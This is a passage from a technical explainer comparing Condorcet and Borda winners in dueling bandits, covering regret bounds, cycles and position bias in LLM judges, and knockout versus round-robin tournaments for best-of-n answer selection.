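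This is a useful gain, but the test was somewhat favorable to SECS. Jamieson and colleagues removed one arm from MSLR-WEB10k because its Borda score was very close to the best and it didn't fit the sparsity pattern. They also replaced a constant of 6 in the elimination rule with 1/2, which makes SECS drop arms much sooner and voids the guarantee. The gain was larger on artificial matrices built to be sparse, where the number of duels grew roughly in proportion to K instead of K².

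### Why Borda regret is higher

The *Borda regret* of a duel is the best Borda score minus the average Borda score of the two arms. In the four-output example, b has the best Borda score and d's is 0.50 lower, so a duel between them adds (0 + 0.50)/2 = 0.25 to the regret. If the learner keeps pulling b through the Borda reduction, each duel still adds 0.22 on average, because the random opponent always has a lower Borda score.

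So the reduction alone can't give low regret. Wu, Jin and colleagues (2023), in *Borda Regret Minimization for Generalized Linear Dueling Bandits*, note that if only the pulled arm counted, a good bandit algorithm would achieve regret of order √T, up to logarithmic factors. Counting the random opponent as well makes the regret grow in proportion to T. For weak regret, which counts only the better arm of each duel, *Duelling Bandits with Weak Regret in Adversarial Environments* proves a bound of order √(KT log K) against the Borda winner. The higher rate below therefore depends on counting both arms.

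A Condorcet learner's most useful duels are often between the best arm and a close rival, and the closer the rival, the less regret each duel adds. A Borda learner may have to compare two excellent arms by dueling each against much weaker ones, which adds the same large regret however close the two excellent arms are. The table compares the two learners for K arms, where the relevant gap between the best arm and each of the others is about Δ. It ignores constants and logarithms and, for Borda, assumes that only duels against much weaker arms are informative.

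| | Condorcet | Borda |
|---|---|---|
| Duels needed to find the winner | K/Δ² | K/Δ² |
| Regret per informative duel | Δ | constant |
| Regret from finding the winner | K/Δ | K/Δ² |
| Regret from never finding it | ΔT | ΔT |
| Gap at which the last two are equal | (K/T)^(1/2) | (K/T)^(1/3) |
| Regret at that gap | √(KT) | K^(1/3) T^(2/3) |

The last row gives the worst-case regret. Regret is lower when the gaps are wider, because the learner finds the winner sooner, or narrower, because a wrong choice adds little regret. For 16 arms and a million duels, the worst-case regret is 4,000 for Condorcet and about 25,000 for Borda. Saha and Gaillard proved the √(KT) upper bound for Condorcet regret. They note that earlier guarantees for Condorcet learners contained a 1/Δ² term, which allowed worst-case regret of order T^(2/3) for Condorcet too.

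The two columns measure different losses, so they don't show that one learner serves its users better. Playing c forever adds no Condorcet regret but adds 0.32 of Borda regret per duel. The ordering reverses only in the worst case. In the four-output example, the 120 duels that find b add about 40 to the Borda regret, while 15,000 duels between b and c add 75 to the Condorcet regret. The Borda learner still does better by this rough count, but its advantage is less than twofold in regret, compared with more than a hundredfold in number of duels.

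### The lower bound

Saha, Koren and Mansour (2021), in *Adversarial Dueling Bandits*, proved that the rate of K^(1/3) T^(2/3) is unavoidable. Their argument divides the arms into good and bad ones, and it works even if the preference matrix never changes. Here is a version with numbers adapted from Wu and colleagues' construction:

- Any two good arms tie, and so do any two bad arms.
- A good arm beats a bad arm with probability 3/4.
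- One good arm is special and beats each bad arm with probability 3/4 + ε.

The good arms have Borda scores of about 5/8, the bad arms about 3/8, and the special arm leads the other good arms by about ε/2. Duels between good arms are fair coin flips, so a learner can identify the special arm only by dueling good arms against bad ones, and each such duel adds at least 1/8 to the regret. Testing all the good arms takes about K/ε² of these duels. A learner that skips this testing incurs regret of about ε/2 per round. When ε is about (K/T)^(1/3), both options give regret of order K^(1/3) T^(2/3).

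In an ordinary bandit, the learner can drop bad arms early, and exploration then adds less regret because only good arms remain. Here the learner always needs the bad arms, so the last exploratory duel adds as much regret as the first. By the Condorcet criterion, this exploration achieves very little, since no arm beats any of the good ones more than half the time.

Saha and colleagues also give an algorithm, Dueling-EXP3, that matches the lower bound up to logarithmic factors, even if an adversary changes the preferences in every round. It draws both arms of each duel independently from the same distribution q, which gradually shifts toward arms with high estimated Borda scores. If i is the first arm and beats j, the algorithm credits i with 1/(K q(i) q(j)). Dividing by q(i) q(j), the probability of that matchup, corrects for how rarely it occurs, so on average each opponent counts equally.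 For example, with four arms, q(i) = 0.7 and q(j) = 0.1, the credit for a win is about 3.6. These credits become very noisy if q(j) is tiny, so the algorithm mixes in uniform exploration at a rate that falls roughly as T^(−1/3), which gives about T^(2/3) exploratory duels over T rounds.

Saha and colleagues show that if the Borda winner leads every other arm by at least Δ throughout, the regret can be as low as order K/Δ², up to logarithmic factors, as in the table.

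### Arms with known features

When there are many arms, the learner can use information about them to run fewer duels. Wu and colleagues assume that each pair of arms has a known list of d features, and that P(i,j) is an increasing function, such as the logistic function, of a weighted sum of those features. The learner then estimates d weights instead of about K²/2 probabilities.

This reduces the dependence on K but not the exponent of T. The hard case has 2^d good arms, each with its own code of d plus and minus signs, and the best arm is the one whose code matches the hidden signs of the weights. Good arms again tie with one another, so the learner can find the signs only by dueling good arms against bad ones. The regret is at least of order d^(2/3) T^(2/3), compared with d√T in the corresponding ordinary bandit problem.

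Wu and colleagues' main algorithm explores first and then exploits. It holds a planned set of duels, chosen to make the estimates accurate for every pair, fits the weights, and computes all the Borda scores from them. It then duels the apparent winner against itself for the remaining rounds. Its regret matches the lower bound up to logarithmic factors. With few enough arms, a different setting gives regret of order (d log K)^(1/3) T^(2/3). For 10,000 arms with 10 features, the factor in front of T^(2/3) falls from about 22 to about 4.5.

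In simulated duels based on crowd workers' comparisons of 100 historical events, the algorithm had lower regret than methods that ignore the features. A standard bandit algorithm with the Borda reduction had regret proportional to T, as expected, because it always chose its second arm at random.

The rate improves if the Bradley-Terry model holds and each arm's score is a weighted sum of its features. Wu and colleagues note that an existing algorithm then achieves Borda regret of order d√T, up to logarithmic factors. Under these assumptions, good arms tie only if they are equally good, so the learner can compare them directly. The slower T^(2/3) rate comes from allowing preferences that no single score per arm can explain.

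### When preferences may or may not change

A learner often can't know in advance whether preferences will stay fixed. Akash and colleagues give algorithms for both the Condorcet and Borda goals that work whether or not preferences change, without being told which case applies. They study *multi-dueling bandits*, where the learner enters m arms in each round and sees only the overall winner. Each arm's chance of winning is the same as if two entries were picked at random and the winner of their duel won the round.

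For Condorcet winners, Akash and colleagues fill the m places with copies of just two arms, which makes each contest a noisier version of an ordinary duel. With m = 4, an arm that wins 90% of its duels against the other wins about 77% of these contests. The gap between the two arms' win rates never shrinks by more than half, so the learner can pass the results straight to Saha and Gaillard's algorithm. That algorithm's guarantees for fixed and changing preferences carry over with larger constants, as long as the same arm stays the Condorcet winner. Akash and colleagues acknowledge that using only two distinct arms wastes the chance to learn about several at once.

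For Borda winners, their algorithm SA-MiDEX begins by assuming that preferences are fixed. It compares every pair several times to get a baseline, then runs successive elimination with random opponents until one arm is left. Meanwhile, it keeps holding occasional random duels. If the results for any pair drift too far from the baseline, it switches permanently to a version of EXP3. Its regret is at most of order

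- K² log(KT) + K log² T + Σ K log(KT)/G(i)² if preferences are fixed, and
- K√(T log(KT)) + K^(1/3) T^(2/3) (log K)^(1/3) if they change.

The bound for changing preferences is close to optimal when T is much larger than K⁴. But the bound for fixed preferences exceeds the best known lower bound, which is of order Σ log T/G(i), by a factor of about K/G(i) for each arm. The baseline also takes about 60,000 rounds before elimination starts, with 16 arms and a million rounds in total.

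### Paying for duels or for what users see

In best-of-n selection, the user never sees the rejected outputs, so Borda regret is irrelevant and only the number of duels matters. The case for choosing a Borda winner can therefore rest on the number of duels needed to identify one, which is small when the Borda gaps are wide. With only a few outputs, the system can also compare every pair instead of drawing opponents at random.

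To measure a Borda score, a live system that learns from its users' choices has to keep showing some of them results it already knows are poor. This matters much less if weak regret is the right measure. Otherwise, the operator can limit how many poor results users see by exploring for a fixed period and then committing to the apparent winner. With 16 arms and a million duels, the worst-case calculation gives an exploration period of roughly 25,000 duels, or 2.5% of the total, ignoring constants and logarithmic factors. If a separate judge can stand in for the users, the operator can run those duels in private, without showing users the poor results.

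## How often the notions disagree in practice

The choice between a Condorcet winner and a Borda winner matters only if the two are often different arms. Research on search engines has directly counted how often they differ. The evidence on language models is less direct, because it mostly concerns how often a judge's preferences form cycles.

### Search rankers

In their work on Copeland winners, Zoghi and colleagues used 136 rankers that each sort documents by a single feature. They simulated 400,000 interleaved comparisons for every pair of rankers and treated the resulting win rates as the true preference matrix. They then drew 10,000 random groups of rankers of each size and looked for the winners in each group.

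The full set of 136 had a Condorcet winner under two standard models of clicking, including one for users who want a particular page, but not when the simulated users wanted to learn about several sides of a topic and kept reading after finding a relevant result. Zoghi and colleagues suspect that these users see more of each ranking, which gives cycles more chances to appear.

The table shows how often the winners overlapped for users who kept reading. The random-walk winner is the arm that a process visits most often if it keeps moving between arms with probabilities based on the preference matrix.

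| | Von Neumann | Borda | Random walk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Copeland | 99.94% | 51.49% | 56.15% |
| Von Neumann | – | 77.66% | 82.11% |
| Borda | – | – | 94.81% |

The near-perfect overlap between Copeland and von Neumann is partly due to a lenient definition. The von Neumann winner is a mixture, and Zoghi and colleagues counted an overlap whenever the mixture gave any weight to the winner it was compared with. In a cycle of three arms, the mixture gives weight to all three, so any of them would count. Even by this definition, the Borda winner had no weight in 22% of the groups.

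The 51.49% figure shows that Copeland and Borda can disagree about half the time on a realistic problem, but it isn't a general rate. It includes groups without a Condorcet winner, so it isn't the share of Condorcet winners that aren't Borda winners. The groups also all come from one matrix, and any two groups of 130 rankers have at least 124 in common, so the results for large groups mostly depend on the same few top rankers.

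### Cycles in the verdicts of language models

In *Investigating Non-Transitivity in LLM-as-a-Judge*, Xu, Ruis and colleagues (2025) tested GPT-4-Turbo and GPT-3.5-Turbo, both now old models, as judges. The judges compared responses from four trios of models to the 805 instructions in AlpacaEval, a benchmark of open-ended tasks. Each judge saw every pair of responses twice in each order, and the researchers averaged the probabilities it gave to each response. They then counted the instructions on which a judge's three preferences within a trio were inconsistent.

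In their main results, they treat any preference between 0.475 and 0.525 as a tie and require ties to be transitive too. Suppose A beats B with probability 0.60, and both beat C with probability 0.51. This counts as a violation because C ties with both A and B while A beats B, even though the order A, B, C fits all three preferences. In an appendix, they repeat the count without ties, so only true cycles count as violations.

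| Trio of models | GPT-4-Turbo, with ties | GPT-4-Turbo, cycles only | GPT-3.5-Turbo, with ties | GPT-3.5-Turbo, cycles only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All far apart | 3.98% | 0.25% | 21.37% | 1.12% |
| One far ahead of two similar models | 5.96% | 1.24% | 22.48% | 0.25% |
| Two similar models far ahead of one | 3.98% | 0.99% | 22.86% | 1.86% |
| All similar | 8.45% | 2.86% | 20.87% | 1.99% |

True cycles are rare here. If the judge picked the winner of each pair by coin toss, 25% of trios would be cyclic, since two of the eight possible outcomes are cycles. GPT-4-Turbo produced the most cycles when the three models were similar. That case is the closest to best-of-n, where all the outputs come from one model.

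GPT-3.5-Turbo looks much less consistent than GPT-4-Turbo only when near-ties are counted. Xu and colleagues suggest that it could hardly tell the responses apart, so its averaged preferences were close to 0.5, and that fixed biases, such as a preference for longer answers, determined the preferences that remained. A judge that always prefers the longer response is transitive, so a low rate of cycles is weak evidence that a judge is good.

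### Position bias

Some judges tend to favor the response in a particular position, which can create cycles. An extreme example is a judge that always picks the first response. If a program puts each pair in a random order, each response is equally likely to win, and a quarter of trios are cyclic. If the program averages the verdicts from both orders, every pair ties and the cycles disappear.

In the trio of similar models, GPT-4-Turbo changed at least one of its three preferences when the order of the outputs changed on 588 of the 805 instructions. These instructions contained 22 of the 23 cycles, and the other was among the 217 on which no preference changed. Xu and colleagues conclude that position bias is a major cause but not the only one. That seems right, although only one instruction in this trio provides evidence of a cycle without position bias. GPT-3.5-Turbo had at least one preference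 that depended on the order on more than 96% of instructions.

Averaging both orders, instead of choosing one at random, reduced GPT-4-Turbo's violations by 17% to 44%, with near-ties included. It slightly increased GPT-3.5-Turbo's violations because it turned so many of that judge's preferences into near-ties.

Reducing position bias doesn't always reduce cycles. When GPT-4-Turbo had to reason in writing before each verdict, the number of instructions with no order-dependent preference rose from 217 to 301, but cycles also rose, from 23 to 47. Giving it a checklist of criteria without the written reasoning left the number of cycles at 23.

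### Newer judges and a different measure

Guan and Du (2026), in *Aspect-wise Pairwise Tournaments for Test-Time Selection*, measured transitivity for two newer judges, Gemini-2.5-Flash and GPT-5-mini. The judges compared solutions to mathematics, chess and general-knowledge problems, using eight prompts that each focused on one aspect, such as logical soundness. Between 93.2% and 97.5% of trios were transitive for Gemini-2.5-Flash, and between 89.2% and 95.7% for GPT-5-mini. Both judges had the fewest transitive trios when comparing how well solutions handled edge cases.

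The transitivity figures don't show that these judges are less consistent than GPT-4-Turbo. The judges could answer "no preference", and Guan and Du don't specify how such answers count toward transitivity. Their method also picks a winner at random when the two orders give different verdicts. If the transitivity figures include these random picks, some of the violations come from the random picks rather than the judge. Position bias was still present. When GPT-5-mini compared solutions written by GPT-5.2, it chose the one it saw first only 32% to 36% of the time.

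*ELSPR* (Yu, Liu and colleagues, 2025) reports a much higher figure for Qwen2.5-Max, 67.96% non-transitivity, but this is a share of responses, not of trios. For each instruction, the paper draws a graph with an arrow from each response to any response that beats it, and arrows both ways if the verdict depends on the order in which the two are presented. A response counts as non-transitive if it belongs to a group of three or more in which you can get from any response to any other by following the arrows, unless all of them tie.

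This measure is very sensitive to ties. Suppose a judge ranks seven responses consistently, except that its choice between the best and the worst depends on which it sees first, which counts as a tie. That one tie creates a loop through the entire ranking, so all seven count as non-transitive. A figure of 68% is therefore compatible with very few true cycles.

These rates don't give the probability that a set of outputs has a Condorcet winner. Eight outputs form 56 trios, so if only 2% of trios are cyclic, the average set of eight contains about one cycle. But a set with a cycle among its weaker outputs still has a Condorcet winner if one output beats all the others.

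### Averages over many prompts

Cycles become rarer when the arms are whole models and each preference is an average over many prompts. Xu and colleagues compared 20 models this way, with GPT-4-Turbo as the judge, and found no cycle in any of the 1,140 trios. Without cycles or exact ties, one arm must beat all the others, so this set had a Condorcet winner.

Gharat, Karamchandani and Nair (2026), in *Cost-Aware Best Arm Identification via Dueling Feedback*, study how to find the best language model when some models cost more to query than others. Their algorithm assumes that a Condorcet winner exists. They report confirming this on real data but give no figures. Their experiments use votes from Chatbot Arena, where people compare two models' answers on tasks that include text, images and search.

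This is encouraging for anyone choosing a model. It is much weaker evidence about best-of-n, which involves only one prompt, so odd verdicts can't be averaged out across prompts.

### What happens as responses multiply

*Statistical Impossibility and Possibility of Aligning LLMs with Human Preferences* (Liu, Long and colleagues, 2025) proves that, under certain assumptions, a Condorcet winner becomes very unlikely when there are many responses. In its setup, at least three labelers each rank all the responses, and one response beats another if most labelers rank it higher.

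The rankings are independent draws from the *Luce model*. This model gives each response i a positive weight w(i) and builds a ranking from the top down. At each step, it picks one of the remaining responses with probability proportional to its weight. If the weights stay between two fixed positive bounds and m stays fixed, the probability of a Condorcet winner shrinks as

n^(1 − m/⌈m/2⌉),

ignoring constants and logarithmic factors, where ⌈m/2⌉ is m/2 rounded up. This is 1/√n for three labelers and 1/n for any even number. The probability of at least one cycle somewhere among the responses approaches 1 exponentially fast.

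A rough argument for three labelers shows where 1/√n comes from:

1. A response fails to be the Condorcet winner if some rival is above it on two of the three lists.
2. If the response is in the top √n of every list, a given rival is above it on two particular lists with probability of about (1/√n)² = 1/n. There are about n rivals, so the response has a reasonable chance of beating them all. If it is much lower on the lists, it almost certainly loses to one of them.
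3. A given response is in the top √n of all three lists with probability of about (1/√n)³. Any of the n responses could manage this, so the total is about n × n^(−3/2) = 1/√n.

For small sets, the decline is less dramatic. If all the weights are equal, the three labelers rank the responses completely at random, and an exact calculation gives these probabilities:

| Number of responses | Probability of a Condorcet winner |
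|---|---|
| 3 | 94% |
| 4 | 89% |
| 8 | 73% |
| 16 | 57% |

These labelers share no standard, so a panel that broadly agrees on what makes an answer good should produce cycles less often. Liu and colleagues also drew random mixtures of the six possible rankings of three responses, and about 6% produced a cycle. They acknowledge that labelers in practice usually rank only a few responses.

The result assumes, among other things, that the weights are bounded. The best response's weight can therefore be at most a fixed multiple of the worst's, so adding responses keeps adding serious rivals. If one answer is correct and the rest are clearly wrong, its advantage may be large enough to persist in a set of any realistic size.

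The fixed panel matters even more. Under the Luce model, the pairwise preferences of a randomly chosen labeler follow the Bradley-Terry model. If P(i,j) describes the whole population, the response with the highest weight is both the Condorcet winner and the Borda winner, however many responses there are, unless two tie for the top. It stops winning in the theorem because a small panel is a noisy sample of the population, and with enough close rivals, one of them beats it by luck. Under these assumptions, the cycles come from having too few labelers for the number of responses, and a larger panel would make the best response easier to find.

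The model also treats a labeler's opinion of each response as independent of the rest. But when a language model's outputs include near copies, a labeler who likes one version will probably like the others. Sixteen outputs may then contain only four or five distinct answers, and a cycle among versions of the same answer hardly matters.

### Noise, stable preferences and majorities

Real cycles can have causes that a larger panel doesn't remove. The right response to a cycle depends on whether it comes from noise in one judge's verdicts, that judge's stable preferences, or majority voting among people whose individual preferences are consistent.

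If noise causes a cycle, more duels help. When Xu and colleagues used one randomly chosen verdict per comparison, they found a cycle among the 20 models in which Qwen1.5-72B beat Yi-34B, Yi-34B beat Claude 3 Opus, and Claude 3 Opus beat Qwen1.5-72B. The cycle disappeared when they averaged four verdicts per comparison. Correcting for position bias requires showing each pair of outputs equally often in both orders, since repeating a comparison in the same order repeats the bias.

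If a judge has stable cyclic preferences, more duels only confirm them. A judge could have such preferences if it compares responses on accuracy, clarity and brevity and picks whichever is better on two of the three. The options are to change the judge or its criteria, or to accept the cycle and use a rule that can handle it. Yu and colleagues tried to train a better judge by removing the roughly one-fifth of training comparisons that conflicted with a consistent order and fine-tuning a smaller Qwen model on the rest. Non-transitivity on their measure fell from 64.28% to 50.50%, but agreement with human annotators rose by only 0.6%, which suggests that most of the judge's mistakes had little to do with cycles.

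Majority preferences can form a cycle even when no individual's preferences do. In the standard example, which Liu and colleagues use, a third of people rank the responses x, y, z, another third y, z, x, and the last third z, x, y. Then x beats y, y beats z, and z beats x, each with probability 2/3. Asking more people only makes the cycle more certain, because no one has made a mistake. Someone has to decide what is fair, for example by adopting the Copeland, Borda or von Neumann winner, or by giving different groups different answers. Panels of language models can have the same problem. Guan and Du's system decides each comparison by a vote among judges that look at different aspects, so the panel's preferences could be cyclic even if each judge's were transitive.

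A preference matrix alone usually can't distinguish these causes. To do that, a researcher has to repeat comparisons with the same judge, in both orders, and check whether each judge's own preferences are consistent.

### Two winners without a cycle

The Condorcet and Borda winners can differ even when there are no cycles, as c and b do in the four-output example. Liu and colleagues show that this can happen with only five labelers. If two rank the responses y₁, y₂, y₃ and three rank them y₃, y₁, y₂, the Condorcet winner is y₃, but the Borda winner is y₁, with a score of 0.70 against 0.60 for y₃.

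A cycle can also exist when the Condorcet and Borda winners are the same. In another of their examples, three responses form a cycle, but a fourth beats each of them with a probability between 0.51 and 0.53. The fourth response is both the Condorcet winner and the Borda winner. The rate of cycles is therefore a poor guide to how often the two winners differ.

Xu and colleagues' comparisons of 20 models contained no cycles, but the margins still made the ranking depend on the choice of opponent. Many benchmarks rank models by their win rate against one fixed baseline, which is a weighted Borda score with all the weight on that baseline. When Xu and colleagues used each of the 20 models as the baseline in turn, only 20% of the models had the same rank in all 20 rankings, and two rankings agreed on the positions of 61% of the models on average.

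When a single judge gives the same verdict every time, as is common, a Condorcet winner is always the Borda winner. Every entry of P between different arms is then 0 or 1, or 1/2 for a tie, so a Condorcet winner wins all its duels and has a Borda score of 1, which no other arm can match. The two winners can differ only if some probabilities lie strictly between 1/2 and 1, as they do when a judge is noisy, when several judges disagree, or when the system uses a judge's stated confidence instead of its verdict. Such probabilities are normal with human judges, who agreed with one another only 65.7% of the time on AlpacaEval, according to Yu and colleagues. Disagreement between Condorcet and Borda is therefore a bigger concern when many people supply the comparisons than when one consistent model does.

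## Choosing among n outputs with a pairwise judge

Best-of-n selection usually chooses among 4 to 64 outputs, all generated before judging starts. A system therefore doesn't need a bandit algorithm such as Double Thompson Sampling, and most work on language models uses simple tournaments.

### Knockouts, round-robins and sampled opponents

A *match* compares two outputs in a tournament through one or more duels. The output that wins the majority of the duels wins the match.

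A *knockout* pairs the outputs at random, drops the losers and repeats until one output is left. In a *round-robin*, the judge compares every output with every other, and the system either counts each output's wins, which is Copeland's rule, or averages its win rates, which is Borda's. To use fewer comparisons, the system can give each output only k random opponents and average its win rate against those.

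| Rule | Matches for n outputs | Matches for n = 8 | Rounds that must run in sequence for n = 8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Knockout | n − 1 | 7 | 3 |
| Round-robin | n(n − 1)/2 | 28 | 1 |
| k sampled opponents each | nk | 8k | 1 |

With eight outputs, sampling k opponents for each output saves matches only if k is 3 or less. With 32 outputs, sampling four opponents for each takes 128 matches instead of 496. Judging each pair in both orders to correct for position bias doubles the number of matches.

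Suppose first that the judge is noiseless, meaning that it always picks the output with the higher preference probability. A Condorcet winner then wins all its matches, so a knockout returns it whatever the bracket. If the pool has no Condorcet winner, the knockout still returns a member of the Smith set, since only another member can eliminate a member, but which one it returns depends on the bracket. In the three-output cycle, the output that sits out the first round always wins. For example, if x plays y first, x wins and then loses to z.

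A round-robin with a noiseless judge returns a Copeland winner, whether it counts wins or averages win rates. If each output is compared with only a sample of the others, a Condorcet winner still wins all its comparisons, but another output may also win all of its own if it is compared only with outputs it beats.

When the judge is noisy, as real judges often are, the number of duels per match matters as much as the kind of tournament. In the four-output example, c beats every other output with probability 0.51, while b always beats d and e. With enough duels per match to detect a 51% preference, a knockout and a round-robin that counts wins both return c. With one duel per match, the knockout returns b 66% of the time and c 26%, and the round-robin, with ties broken at random, returns b 66% of the time and c 24%. In that round-robin, b wins 2.49 duels on average and c wins 1.53, which are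 their Borda scores multiplied by three. So a system that duels each pair once and counts wins is estimating Borda scores, even if its designers call the rule Copeland's.

### When a knockout finds a correct answer

The usual alternative to a tournament is majority voting, which returns the model's most common answer, though that may not be the best one. *Provable Scaling Laws for the Test-Time Compute of Large Language Models* (Chen, Pan and colleagues, 2024) describes a model that gives the correct answer 45% of the time and one particular wrong answer 46% of the time, so taking more samples makes majority voting more likely to return the wrong answer. *Compare to Correct* (Hua, Xu and colleagues, 2026) gives a similar example with seven complete rankings of three answers. Answer A comes first most often, in three rankings, but four rankings place B above A and five place B above C, so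 B is the Condorcet winner.

Chen and colleagues ask when a tournament's chance of success approaches 100% as it uses more computation. They treat every answer as simply correct or incorrect. Their guarantee for the knockout has two conditions:

- The model gives a correct answer with probability at least p, where p is above 0.
- In a duel between any correct answer and any incorrect one, the judge picks the correct answer with probability at least q, where q is above 1/2.

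With N sampled answers and K independent duels per match, the probability that the knockout returns an incorrect answer is at most

(1 − p)^N + ⌈log₂ N⌉ × exp(−2K(q − 1/2)²).

The first term is the chance that the pool contains no correct answer. For the second, pick any correct answer in the pool and follow its path to the final. If it loses to another correct answer, follow that one instead. The knockout succeeds if the judge makes no mistake in the matches along this path, regardless of mistakes elsewhere in the bracket. The path has at most ⌈log₂ N⌉ matches, and Hoeffding's inequality bounds the chance of a mistake in each.

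Suppose the model is right 20% of the time, the judge is right 70% of the time, and the system samples 32 answers and holds 80 duels per match. Then

- the chance of having no correct answer is 0.8³² ≈ 0.0008,
- the chance of a mistake on the path is at most 5 × exp(−6.4) ≈ 0.0083,

so the knockout fails at most about 0.9% of the time. It makes 2,512 calls to a model, 32 to write answers and 2,480 to judge them. Hoeffding's inequality is pessimistic here, and using the exact chance that a majority of 80 duels goes wrong brings the bound down to about 0.13%.

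Chen and colleagues also prove that adding candidates is enough, even with one duel per match. If a share s of the answers in one round is correct, the expected share in the next round is at least s + (2q − 1)s(1 − s). With the same model and judge, this lower bound rises from 20% to 26% after one round and to 63% after five, so a knockout of 32 answers with single duels succeeds at least 63% of the time. With 1,024 answers, it succeeds at least 94% of the time but takes 2,047 calls. Repeating duels among 32 answers guarantees 99% with only slightly more calls, 2,512, so it is the better use of calls here.

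This comparison assumes that the duels are independent, which is often untrue when language models judge them. Chen and colleagues ran the judges at a low temperature, which makes a model's output less random. With a single judging model, going beyond two duels per match (one in each order) brought little further gain. A judge that prefers a particular wrong answer will keep preferring it, so the second condition fails for that pair however large K is.

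Mixing models can help with this. Suppose one model answers a problem correctly 20% of the time and judges answers to it with 70% accuracy, while a second model never solves it and judges at random. Using each for half the calls gives p = 0.1 and q = 0.6, which meet both conditions. If the models' roles are reversed on another problem, the mixture can solve both problems, while each model alone can solve only one.

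### When a league finds a correct answer

Chen and colleagues' other method, which they call a league, compares each answer with K opponents drawn at random from the pool and returns the answer with the highest average win rate. In a large pool, this answer is the weighted Borda winner with opponents drawn from the base model.

The league's guarantee does not need every correct answer to beat every incorrect one. It needs a group of "correct and strong" answers, which the model produces with probability at least r. Each of these must have an average win rate against the model's outputs that is at least Δ higher than that of any incorrect answer. Other correct answers can be as weak as they like. The probability of failure is then at most

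(1 − r)^N + 2N exp(−KΔ²/8) + 2N exp(−(N − 1)Δ²/8).

The first term accounts for pools without a strong correct answer, and the second accounts for bad luck in an answer's K duels. The third arises because the N − 1 possible opponents are only a sample of what the model might write.

For 32 answers and a margin of 0.2, the third term alone is 64 × exp(−0.155) ≈ 55. A probability can't exceed 1, so the bound is vacuous. Raising K doesn't help because K doesn't appear in that term. The term drops below 1 only with about 1,600 answers.

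This is a weakness of the proof more than of the league. Chen and colleagues show that when a problem has one correct and one incorrect answer, and the correct one wins 70% of duels, the margin is exactly 0.2, whatever share of the model's outputs is correct. An unusual mix of opponents therefore raises or lowers both win rates together, so the risk in the third term is very small. With 80 duels per answer, each measured win rate is typically off by about 0.055, so the league would rarely choose the wrong answer.

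The league has a disadvantage when good answers are rare, because it needs many duels to tell the best ones apart. In another of the paper's examples, the model writes a correct answer A and a plausible wrong answer B equally often, and both beat the remaining answers 90% of the time. The margin between A and B is 2α(q − 1/2), where α is the probability of sampling each and q is the probability that A beats B. If α = 0.05 and q = 0.7, the margin is 0.02. A league needs roughly 100 times as many duels to detect this margin as to detect a margin of 0.2. The Borda reduction is slow for the same reason when only two of 16 answers are good.

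### Two examples that separate the guarantees

Each guarantee covers some cases that the other doesn't. Chen and colleagues show this with two examples. In both, the model writes answer A 20% of the time, B 20% and C 60%, and only A is correct.

| | A beats B | A beats C | B beats C | Average win rates of A, B, C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First example | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.9 | 0.58, 0.72, 0.40 |
| Second example | 0.4 | 0.9 | 0.5 | 0.72, 0.52, 0.42 |

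In the first example, A beats both wrong answers, so the knockout's conditions hold. But B beats the common answer C by a much wider margin than A does, so the league returns B. In the second, A loses to B, which breaks the knockout's second condition, but A has the highest average win rate because it beats C so often.

Chen and colleagues compare only the conditions and don't run the tournaments on these examples. With 32 sampled answers, the chances of returning A are roughly as follows.

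| | League, many duels | Knockout, one duel per match | Knockout, many duels per match |
|---|---|---|---|
| First example | under 1% | 39% | over 99% |
| Second example | over 99% | 62% | 17% |

Extra duels make the knockout much better in the first example and much worse in the second. In the second, A often survives a match against B by luck when the match is a single duel, but B always eliminates A once matches are long enough to reflect the judge's true preference. Without a way to check the answers, we can't tell which case applies, so running more duels per match relies on the judge being right about the pairs that matter.

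### How much the rule matters on exam questions

Chen and colleagues ran both methods on GPQA, a set of graduate-level multiple-choice questions, with Llama-3.1-70B, Qwen2.5-72B and a mixture of the two. The models judged their own answers with four duels per match, and the league was a full round-robin. With the mixture, the knockout's accuracy rose from 45% with one answer to 55% with 64, and the league's rose to 53% with 16. When both methods had the same candidates, neither was consistently ahead, and the differences were small. Chen and colleagues ran each setting once and reported no error bars, so these small differences are weak evidence that either method is better.

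The knockout and the round-robin differ much more in the number of duels they use than in their results. For 16 candidates, the knockout uses 60 duels and the round-robin uses 480. The round-robin can avoid some of the extra duels by pairing each candidate with only a sample of opponents, since its accuracy stopped improving after about four or five opponents per candidate.

On questions where the judge seemed to favor correct answers over incorrect ones more than half the time, the mixture's knockout accuracy rose from 55% to 80% as the pool grew. Gains also varied by subject on MMLU-Pro, another multiple-choice exam, where all three setups improved steadily on engineering questions but Llama did better than the other two on philosophy. Chen and colleagues suggest that reading two chains of reasoning side by side exposes mistakes but can't supply a fact that the model doesn't know.

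*Reward Reasoning Model* (2025) found a similarly small difference between a knockout and a round-robin scored by Elo ratings, the system used in chess. Its judges, trained by reinforcement learning to reason at length before choosing between two responses, chose among eight solutions to each problem in MATH, a set of competition problems.

| Judge | Knockout, 7 duels | Round-robin, 28 duels | Knockout, 8 duels per match | Round-robin, 8 duels per match |
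|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7 billion parameters | 88.2% | 88.5% | 88.7% | 88.8% |
| 32 billion parameters | 90.0% | 90.3% | 90.4% | 90.5% |

The round-robin was always ahead, but by at most 0.3 points, while moving to the larger judge added about 1.7. For pools of 32 responses, the same paper used only the knockout, which takes 31 matches instead of 496. With the larger judge, the knockout chose a correct answer on 61.1% of GPQA questions, compared with 44.0% for a conventional reward model that scores each response separately. The two results differ in both judge and method, so they don't show how much of the gain came from judging responses in pairs. PairJudge, an earlier reward model trained on 432,000 comparisons, also uses a knockout to pick mathematical solutions.

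### Judging one aspect at a time

Guan and Du's Aspect-wise Pairwise Tournaments keeps the knockout but changes how the judge decides each match. The judge compares the two solutions on five aspects, one at a time, and the solution with more votes advances. If the judge sees each pair in both orders, a pool of eight solutions takes 7 matches × 5 aspects × 2 orders = 70 calls.

They tested three models as writers, with smaller models as judges in most cases, on two mathematics competitions (AIME and HMMT), a set of very hard multiple-choice questions (Humanity's Last Exam) and two chess tasks. In chess validity, the model completes a legal move. In chess optimality, it suggests the best move, and a chess engine scores the resulting position in pawns. The tournament had the best result in 14 of 15 combinations of model and task. The table shows the results for GPT-5.2 with GPT-5-mini as the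 judge. "Approvals" means the judge approves or rejects each solution separately on each of the same five aspects. "Generic knockout" means each match is decided by a vote of five answers to a plain question about which solution is better.

| Task | Majority voting | Approvals by aspect | Generic knockout | Knockout by aspect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIME | 66.0% | 78.0% | 69.3% | 82.7% |
| HMMT | 26.9% | 36.6% | 31.2% | 39.8% |
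| Humanity's Last Exam | 12.0% | 12.7% | 11.0% | 15.0% |
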